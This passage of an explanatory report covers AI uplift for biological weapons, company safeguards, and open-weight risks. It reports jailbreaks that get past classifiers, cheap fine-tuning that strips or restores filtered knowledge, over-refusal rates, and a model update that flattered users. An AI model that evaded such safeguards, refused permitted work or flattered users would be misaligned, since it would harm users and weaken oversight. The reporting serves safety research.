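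Hong and colleagues calculated that, because the internet group rarely succeeded, their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and about a 75% chance if models tripled them. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with models raising it more than two and a half times.

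To get a more precise estimate, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. On a typical task of this kind, the estimated success rate with AI models was 1.42 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that AI models helped at all was about 85%. The researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis. It is still the best single figure available, and it suggests a modest benefit that might be zero.

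The trial is strong evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, though it does not support the claim that models are useless in a laboratory. Forecasters predicted that 27% of people with models would finish, which would have been about 21 of the 77, but only four did. Even at the top of the interval, models would raise a success rate of 6.6% to only about 17%, and most beginners would still fail.

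The trial also left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face. Participants did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one continuous project. On the other hand, they had only four hours a day, could not study at home, and stopped after eight weeks, whereas a determined person could take a year. The success rates therefore do not show how likely a beginner with a chatbot would be to make a virus, which the trial was not designed to estimate. The comparison between the groups is more informative than either group's rate.

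An earlier and much smaller laboratory trial had a similar result. In 2025 Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory and gave them a task lasting several days. Some had a reasoning model and the others had only the internet. The results favoured the model but were not statistically significant, which was almost inevitable with ten people. In two groups of five, for example, a split of four successes to one would occur by chance about one time in ten.

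### Why success on paper did not carry over

The two main studies both tested beginners and used many of the same models in the same year. Yet the models more than tripled the number of correct answers in the written study and made little visible difference to completed work in the laboratory study. This is partly because a written test gives credit for each correct answer, whereas a laboratory task succeeds only if a long series of decisions and physical actions all go well enough.

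Another part is practical skill, the tacit knowledge that sceptics emphasise. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, while a chatbot has to describe these in words. Models can also interpret photographs, but 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded one.

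The participants' difficulty in using the models well may have mattered too. Exam questions come from experts, who use the right terms and include the relevant details, which a beginner may not recognize. However, Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

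*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) offers an explanation that puts more of the blame on the models. It describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at a step in one of the core tasks, done entirely on a computer, in which participants had to work out which materials to combine and how. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who got that far had requested the right materials, but only 12 went on to succeed. The other 44 seemed to have known what to do but failed at the physical work.

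The notebooks are inconsistent with this. Many participants had requested several options, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method, often after bad advice from a model. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the manual part was therefore as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original figures imply.

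Rodriguez and colleagues note that those who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway. That is quite likely for some of them, since the 29 who got through were probably more capable than the rest. Still, the reanalysis weakens the most popular reading of the trial. Sceptics had taken the trial as proof that the need for practical skill protects against misuse whatever the models can do. If wrong advice caused a good share of the failures, some of that protection came from defects in the models that developers are working to fix.

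In October 2026, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the need for tacit knowledge was never as strong a protection against misuse as people thought. They describe a range of laboratory skills, from manual techniques, which take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, to the judgement needed to diagnose an undocumented failure, which takes years. In their view, people who speak of a single barrier overestimate how hard the easy skills are, and the simplest routes to misuse require only those skills.

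The trial partly supports this. More than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, which many specialists had expected beginners to fail at without a mentor. But only nine of 153 people completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, in a laboratory already equipped for them. Jia and colleagues also point to the many students who acquire laboratory skills every year, some of them still at school. But most of those students have teachers who catch their mistakes early, so their success doesn't show how well a model can replace a teacher, which is the question in dispute.

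### Novices or experts?

Researchers also disagree about whom to test. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, distinguishes two risks that experts raised in interviews. Models may let more people do what specialists already do, and they may let people who are already capable do something worse. A trial with novices can provide evidence only about the first risk.

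Testing novices matters because there are many of them, so models that helped them enough would greatly enlarge the group of possible attackers. Brent and McKelvey go further than most in arguing that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The Active Site trial is evidence against a strong version of that claim, at least for beginners using the models of that time. Brent and McKelvey could fairly answer that a study of average volunteers provides little information about the rare person who is exceptionally persistent.

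People who favor testing experts argue that even a large improvement would leave a beginner unable to do the work, while a trained biologist may lack only one or two things. If models ever make anyone newly dangerous, people with some training will probably come first, and trials with beginners will detect the risk late. Skilled users also get more out of a model. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. The errors included guesses presented as figures, and quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten. An expert might spot these errors, but a beginner would have no reason to doubt them.

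Experts may need a model less, though. When biology experts rated the help they had received from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4, the median was 2, meaning that the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4, the rating for insights that only a world-leading specialist could offer.

Anthropic's thresholds reflect the same division. The first covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make a known weapon. Anthropic cannot say with confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has crossed this threshold, and applies safeguards as if it had. The second covers models that could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 falls short of this threshold because its original ideas are weak, its strategic judgement is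 poor, and it makes mistakes that take expertise to catch. Anthropic thought Sonnet 5, a smaller model, would give unskilled attackers limited help, but was unsure how much it might speed up attackers who already have expertise.

The people most worth testing may be biology graduates and scientists from neighbouring specialties, who fall between novices and specialists. They have basic bench skills and far outnumber specialists, and the crop exercises suggest that a model can supply much of the knowledge they lack. Yet the published laboratory trials have tested only novices. Trials with experts will be harder to run, according to METR, because experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research closer to real weapons needs stricter oversight. Money is a smaller obstacle. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing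 a major benchmark, although it took a four-person team more than a year.

### What newer models change

All the laboratory evidence comes from models that are well over a year old. Companies released four new leading models during the Active Site trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and give better answers to badly worded questions. Both improvements should help beginners in particular, because beginners word their questions badly and cannot recognise a wrong answer.

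If all 60 people who reached the computer step had received correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded by hand, about 25 would have completed that task instead of 12. This rough estimate is optimistic because the people who had been misled were probably less skilled on average. It also covers only one of the three core tasks, and another was just as difficult for beginners. Better advice would probably have raised the number who completed everything, but nobody can say by how much without running the trial again.

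Robots may also take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests in which models act as agents and carry out several steps by themselves, a model wrote the program for a laboratory robot. After the model corrected its programming errors, the robot completed a routine procedure successfully in all three real runs. Three runs are few, and the method helps only someone who has such a robot and can stock it. But where a robot does the work, the user's manual skill no longer matters, which somewhat weakens the argument that people without practical skill can't carry out biological work even with a model's help.

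Other tests from the second half of 2026 found clear limits. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records and asked agents to choose the next experiment. The best performers, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met only about 41% of the criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but poor at deciding what to do next, although a one-sentence hint showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. An expert could easily supply such a hint but a novice could not, which is one more reason to expect trained users to benefit first.

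SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* similarly concluded that the OpenAI model gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks but still needed a person to make up for its limited judgement. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, partly because existing tests use tidy images chosen for publication and may miss the ambiguity of daily work. GPT-6 Astra did better on these tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI still found areas where models fell short.

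AI's usefulness in ordinary science shows the same unevenness. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which researchers said they used AI a great deal, but that it was helping them less in the laboratory. In one exception, reported in OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes that made a standard procedure 79 times as efficient. That figure measures the improvement in the procedure, not uplift, but it does show that a model's advice can be very useful to people who are able to carry it out.

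Anthropic says that Fable 5, the general-use version of its 2026 model, can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Researchers have not yet published a laboratory trial of comparable size with models of that generation, and in November Rodriguez and colleagues still described such a trial as future work. METR recommends running one about every six months, so that companies can check whether the quick tests they use at each release still predict what people can do. The next trial would be most informative if it included people with some training as well as novices. It would also need many more participants, or easier tasks, so that a doubling of the success rate would not go undetected again.

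## How do companies restrict weapons information in the models they host?

Companies have restricted weapons information in their models' answers without waiting for conclusive trials of how much the models help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each combine several safeguards, so one may stop a request that another misses.

Suppose a user asks a hosted model why an experiment with a virus keeps failing. The user might be a vaccine researcher or someone who wants a weapon. The company hosting the model has a usage policy, has trained the model to handle such questions, and runs classifiers on both the question and the answer. It may also have records of what else the user has asked.

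### The usage policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to use its products to design, produce or acquire biological weapons or explosive devices, to plan their deployment, or to facilitate any act of violence. These rules mostly concern the user's purpose, so the question that the vaccine researcher may ask would break them if it came from someone who wants a weapon. No program can observe a purpose directly, so the policy covers things that technical safeguards can only infer, including what the user later does with the answer.

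A policy's main practical use is to give the company grounds to act, since a policy can't stop anyone willing to ignore it. If Anthropic suspects a user has broken the rules, it may warn the user, limit the account or close it.

Anthropic used to ban weapons work in general terms that TechStory called broad and subjective. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a new version, which took effect in September 2025. *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* compared the old and new wording and found that the policy now named high-yield explosives and biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. The current policy also names improvised explosive devices. A specific list is easier to enforce because it helps staff and classifier builders decide what counts as a violation.

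Anthropic tells users that its classifiers block some legitimate requests, so a blocked answer does not by itself mean they have broken the policy. Anthropic may also make exceptions to the policy, agreeing to different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

### Training the model to refuse

A model without safety training will try to answer a question about weapons as it would any other, so developers train it further on examples of requests and the responses they want. For its biology examples, OpenAI started from scenarios of how an attacker might proceed and used a mix of invented and real requests. Developers can also remove some dangerous information from the data before training, which matters more for models that anyone can download.

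Besides training its models to refuse, OpenAI trains them to give what it calls a safe completion, an answer that stays within its safety rules and may leave part of the question unanswered. Asked about the failing experiment, a model might explain what commonly goes wrong in such work without diagnosing this particular failure. A classifier can't write a more general answer like this, because it can only block an answer or send the question elsewhere.

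OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how three of its models responded to biology requests when no classifiers were running.

| Type of request and desired result | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe response | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: safe response | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless: no over-refusal | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, unsafe responses to severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while over-refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI called this a substantial improvement in safety and a slight regression on over-refusal.

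OpenAI chose these test requests itself. SecureBio used its own requests and tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The changes are in the same direction as in OpenAI's test, but the refusal rate is much lower. Part of the gap may exist because OpenAI wants its model to answer some requests that SecureBio thinks it should refuse.

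OpenAI also tested the models on prompts written to defeat their training. Astra resisted 98.2% of the prompts about severe biological harm, while GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 10.3%. This comparison exaggerates the improvement because OpenAI had other models write the prompts to defeat earlier versions. But half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, so Astra's resistance probably extends beyond the attacks it was trained on.

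### Classifiers on the request and the answer

OpenAI checks every conversation in two stages. A fast classifier checks whether the subject is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Only if it is does a slower model analyze the response, classify the type of threat, if any, and block the response if the risk is high. The question about the failing experiment would almost certainly reach the second stage.

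For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. If the activations resemble patterns that precede harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether it should continue. These classifiers use evidence that isn't visible to someone reading the conversation.

Classifiers add the most protection when they make different mistakes from the model. Suppose the model wrongly answers 5% of dangerous requests, and the classifier would fail to block answers to 5% of them. If the mistakes are independent, 0.25% of dangerous requests get an answer, but if both fail on the same requests, 5% do, the same as with no classifier. OpenAI trains its biology classifiers separately from the model for this reason, although it has not published how often both fail on the same requests.

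Anthropic has published the most detailed measurements. It trains its system, Constitutional Classifiers, from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to allow. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 86% of attempts to get around the model's training succeeded in automated tests without the classifiers, and 4.4% succeeded with them. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system needed 23.7% more computing power and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic then offered rewards to people who could defeat the system, and participants found one universal method, meaning one that worked across many questions.

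The extra computation made the first system hard to use in a commercial product. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) describes a successor that needs one-fortieth of the computation of the paper's baseline, a classifier that reads each request and answer together. The successor refused 0.05% of real traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model would give. That is a demanding standard for attackers, because someone who got seven such answers would still have failed.

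An extra 0.38% means 3,800 more refusals per million harmless requests, while a rate of 0.05% means 500. But an average over all traffic can hide a much higher refusal rate for a few users. If one request in a hundred concerned biology, and all the refusals fell on those requests, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing 5% of biology questions.

Determined testers still get past the safeguards of hosted models, as GAO's investigators did on all four platforms they tried. OpenAI worries less about a single response getting through, because it expects someone making a biological weapon to need tailored troubleshooting help over many steps. On this view, safeguards that sometimes fail are still useful if they make the whole project slow and unreliable. This argument is plausible for biology but weaker for an attack where one good answer might be enough.

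### Reviewing the account over time

The question about the failing experiment would be more concerning if the same account had asked 50 related questions over two months. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time could pass every one of them. A company that reviews the whole account can notice repeated attempts, or a series of questions that together amount to a weapons project.

When an account passes certain risk levels, OpenAI runs a deeper automated review, and in some cases a person reviews the account too. The company can then add monitoring, restrict what the account can access, ask the user to apply for verified access, or close the account. It can also make Astra respond more cautiously, declining a wider range of dual-use requests, so the same question may get a full answer on one account and a vaguer one on another. OpenAI decides separately whether to tell the police.

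OpenAI admits that acting against whole accounts is imprecise in a dual-use field. When another business builds a product on OpenAI's model, thousands of people may share one account, and closing it would cut them all off. OpenAI therefore lets the business attach an identifier to each user's requests.

This kind of review also requires keeping records, which conflicts with privacy. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that the company keeps data from this model, its most capable one for general use, for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Anthropic has arrangements with some business customers to keep none of their data. It is developing a way to run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems, and eligible customers can continue without it until it is ready. For those customers, the company has much less evidence for detecting harmless-looking questions that add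 up to something dangerous.

### General science and operational help

In biology, companies restrict information partly by subject and partly by the kind of help requested. OpenAI's classifiers restrict help that would make dual-use laboratory work easier, such as troubleshooting certain experiments, improving a method or scaling up a process. Explaining how a vaccine works is general science, but fixing a particular experiment is operational help, so a question about a failing experiment may be restricted even when a vaccine researcher asks it. This approach is sensible if models help most with execution, but it also restricts the help working scientists want most.

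Anthropic gives two examples of legitimate work that includes a step that looks dangerous out of context. Scientists make live vaccines by growing the pathogen they want to protect against, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. A malicious user can also disguise his project as research.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* advises against filtering by scientific field in this way. Anthropic did so because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Blocked users still got an answer from Opus 5, a less capable model. This fallback, as Anthropic calls it, withholds the extra help that only the strongest model could give, without refusing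 most users outright.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly go to Fable 5. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, as do some that are very likely harmless but fall within the classifier's safety margin. Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use content, but it gave no figure for how much the classifier missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change made the model less safe.

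### Capability thresholds

Such safeguards are expensive and annoy users, so companies try to apply the strongest ones only to models that need them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. The company judges mainly from test results whether a model has reached that level.

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Like other developers that year, it could not rule out that its model would help a novice make a biological weapon, though it had not concluded that it would. That July, OpenAI similarly treated *ChatGPT agent*, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry, although the product's system card says the company did not have "definitive evidence" that it would give such help. OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to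 release models that pass its thresholds until it has built sufficient safeguards.

OpenAI rates a model High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. Its top rating, Critical, applies if the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human intervention. To decide whether Astra should be rated High, OpenAI gave it four tests of laboratory troubleshooting and compared its scores with experts' scores. The adjusted scores count every refusal as correct, because the model may refuse questions it could answer correctly.

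| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts three of the four tests as passed, but the tacit knowledge score depends on the adjustment, which gives full credit for refusals. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and declined to fully answer another 16. It was right on about 86% of the 44 it did attempt, so it would probably have passed without that credit. OpenAI is considering retiring this test and the one on unpublished protocols because models may be close to the highest scores the tests can usefully measure.

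The thresholds are also only a rough measure of the danger. A model that beats most experts on a written test may still give a beginner little help in the laboratory, as the Active Site trial found. OpenAI accepts this and treats Astra as High as a precaution, though further laboratory studies might overturn that classification.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google also sets "alert thresholds", intended to be reached before the critical level so that the company has time to respond. In April 2026 it added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. The framework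 requires an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards for models at either level. For models at the critical level, it also requires a safety case, a written argument that releasing the model is acceptable.

By late 2026, these precautions had become routine for the strongest models. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models, released in November, High in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic now releases the same underlying model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Fable, which is for general use, has more safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Fable 5.2, also released in November, still sends many biology questions to Opus 5. Google reports its results separately for each model, and in July 2026 its list in Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* named only Gemini 3 Pro.

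### Explosives and attack planning

Companies apply the most layers of protection to biology because they wrote their frameworks for the most severe harm. OpenAI's and Google's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons but have no category for conventional explosives or for planning an attack. OpenAI's two-stage classifiers for severe risks cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

For explosives, companies rely more on usage policies, model training and account reviews. The training seems fairly effective against plain requests, since models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark refused most of those about explosives. Requests for help building a bomb are also easy to recognise by their subject. Mining engineers and chemists have legitimate questions about explosives, but few people need a chatbot's help with an improvised device.

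Attack plans consist mostly of ordinary facts, so a classifier that sorts requests by topic has almost nothing to detect. A company also can't easily set a capability threshold for planning, because it can't point to expert knowledge that a safe model would lack. Any model that can organise a wedding or an evacuation drill has most of the relevant ability, and removing that ability would make the model useless for much ordinary work.

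OpenAI tests its models on conversations about violence in which typically no single message reveals a harmful intention, but the whole exchange does. It has also added a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to requests for help with planning violent attacks, including when it can take actions itself. Astra resisted 98.3% of the prompts about severe violence that other models had written to defeat OpenAI's training, and 94.7% of those about moderate violence. These results are a poor guide to how Astra would respond to someone who plans an attack but gives no sign of it.

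### Companies that grade themselves

The companies that earn money from releasing a model also choose the thresholds, design most of the tests, grade the results and decide whether to release it. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and the leadership decides. At Google, an internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Critics have also accused Google of breaking promises about disclosure. Fortune (2025) reported that the company launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report that, according to critics, it had promised to the US government and at an international summit. Results had appeared by July, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed biological and chemical tests of the model in moderate detail. The same document, which compared seven companies, listed more than ten such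 tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1.

Google's rules for accepting risk allow it to consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own model would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release decision, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them. Google acknowledges part of the problem, writing that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

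The companies reply that nobody yet has a better method. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science of measuring these risks is still developing. OpenAI keeps part of its safeguards report private, saying the details could help attackers, though it shares some sensitive material with trusted outsiders. Both arguments have merit, but the subjectivity and secrecy make it hard for others to tell whether a company assessed the risks carefully or reached the conclusion that suited it.

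Companies also cite outside testing. OpenAI hired four private organisations to attack Astra's safeguards, and none found a method that met its criteria for a serious failure. That autumn, SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version with the classifiers switched off rarely refused the requests in one of its misuse tests, which earlier models had refused. The versions with full safeguards refused every time, so the classifiers were masking a gap in the model's own training. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version that refused all the requests without the classifiers.

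SecureBio first received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It found the gap only because OpenAI chose to provide a version without the classifiers. An ordinary user could not have found it, because the product would have refused anyway.

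## What can be done about models that anyone can download?

When SecureBio found the gap in GPT-6.2 Astra's training, OpenAI's classifiers were already covering it, and the company could still correct the model. Neither remedy works once people have downloaded an open-weight model. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the classifiers, and the company has no account to review and can't see the questions. The download includes the model's training to refuse, but people can remove that training by altering the model, then share the altered copy with others who lack the skill to make one.

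Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show why this matters. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

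### How far behind are they?

Casper and colleagues put open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best hosted ones, using estimates from 2024 and 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives a shorter gap of "several months", also based on an estimate from 2025. These figures describe general ability, and the gap in biology may differ.

The gap between open-weight and hosted models limits what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. If the gap is a year at most, by some time in 2026 people could download models as capable as those that developers released with extra biological safeguards in 2025. The safeguards would then delay access to those abilities by a year at most, not prevent it. That delay would still be useful if governments used it to tighten controls on materials, for example.

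The delay may be longer for people with little money or skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that running and altering the largest open-weight models takes a great deal of computing power and expertise, but adds that a well-equipped group can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for everyone else.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

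A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. Models learn most of what they know from an enormous collection of text, and developers can remove selected documents from it before training, which is called filtering. If someone later removes the model's safeguards, this does not reveal knowledge the model never had.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of identical design from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. Each had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

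The filter first searched each document for about 6,000 terms typical of the topic. If a document contained at least two of them, a classifier judged whether it was really about dual-use biology. The collection held more than 400 million documents, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the research group that led the work. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list had flagged, which was about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase.

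O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' remaining knowledge with biology questions from the WMDP benchmark, which are a proxy for dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves. The original questions were too easy to guess, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the researchers removed those that models could answer from the options alone. When the models had to assess each answer without seeing the others, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models that the researchers had trained afterwards to suppress the topic.

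The filtered models lost no measurable ability in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension, but the filter also removed a lot of harmless text from their training data. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), it caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Standard tests might not detect the resulting gaps in the models' knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, although a working virologist probably would.

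Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained new models on the rest. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Filtering therefore removed a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-percentage-point advantage over guessing. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, writing, programming or harmless chemistry and biology.

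The classifier that did best on Chen and colleagues' artificial test documents needed too much computing power to run on the whole collection, so they used it only to recheck documents flagged by a less demanding classifier. A model trained on the text filtered this way did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. Developers therefore can't rely on a filter's accuracy on sample documents to show that it works, and have to test the finished model.

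### Can people put the knowledge back?

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so a filter is useful only if the missing knowledge is difficult to restore. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on the topic, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, which matters because businesses often adapt a model to their own documents and can weaken its safeguards by accident.

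A safeguard ten times better than a weak one may still not be good enough. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing needed to reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the amount of training is not large, but expect the right text to be harder to obtain than the computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of actually dangerous material would require rarer expertise. This argument is good for a novice working alone but weaker for a trained biologist who already has the relevant papers, and only one such person has to succeed and share the altered model.

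Researchers have since tried to make filtering more precise and harder to reverse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and passages instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents was less effective, with results matching an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The model filtered by words and passages scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, and filtering had a stronger effect on larger models.

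Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as a stand-in. They filtered out medical documents, but also used some of them at regular intervals during training to push the model away from predicting such text. For a model with about one billion weights, restoring its grasp of medical text then took 20 times as much further training as after filtering alone (2.1 million tokens, up from 0.1 million). That is still only about 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model. These numbers are not comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies measured recovery differently.

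Another approach is to let the model learn the dangerous material, but only in a part that the developer can delete. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a separate module for each of four subjects, including virology and nuclear physics. When the model trained on a virology text, only the virology module could change. In models with up to 5 billion weights, deleting a module removed the subject about as well as filtering did, and was about as hard to reverse. One training run gives 16 versions, since each module can be kept or deleted. A company could therefore publish a version without virology and keep the complete one on its own service. Anthropic collaborated on the research but has not used the method in Claude and may never do so, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*.

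The least encouraging follow-up concerns specialised biological models, which work with proteins instead of ordinary language. When Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data, the models became worse at predictions about viruses but stayed about as good at everything else. Training on the missing data then restored performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so developers can't count on an attacker lacking it. The researchers conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on access to the models or the data.

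Few developers of such tools have even used filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards.

### What filtering leaves behind

A filtered model can still use information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions, each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the models did well. Additional training to suppress the topic helped, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

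They suggest that this gives an attacker little, because a person who can find the right paper can read it without a model. That seems too optimistic, because much of a model's help with public information comes from explaining it and applying it to a particular problem, and a filtered model may still be able to do some of that. But a model that lacks the background may, like an untrained person, be worse at finding the right paper and noticing errors. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

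O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. If so, it would do almost nothing to stop models from helping with attacks on venues, which depend on ordinary facts and general planning ability. Filtering might work better for explosives because they involve specific chemistry, but the studies above did not test them separately.

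It is also hard to find out how well filtering works in the models people download. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. But Casper and colleagues cite a study by OpenAI researchers that found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Stella Biderman, who helped lead the work on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such methods, partly because of competition and copyright.

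### Testing and releasing in stages

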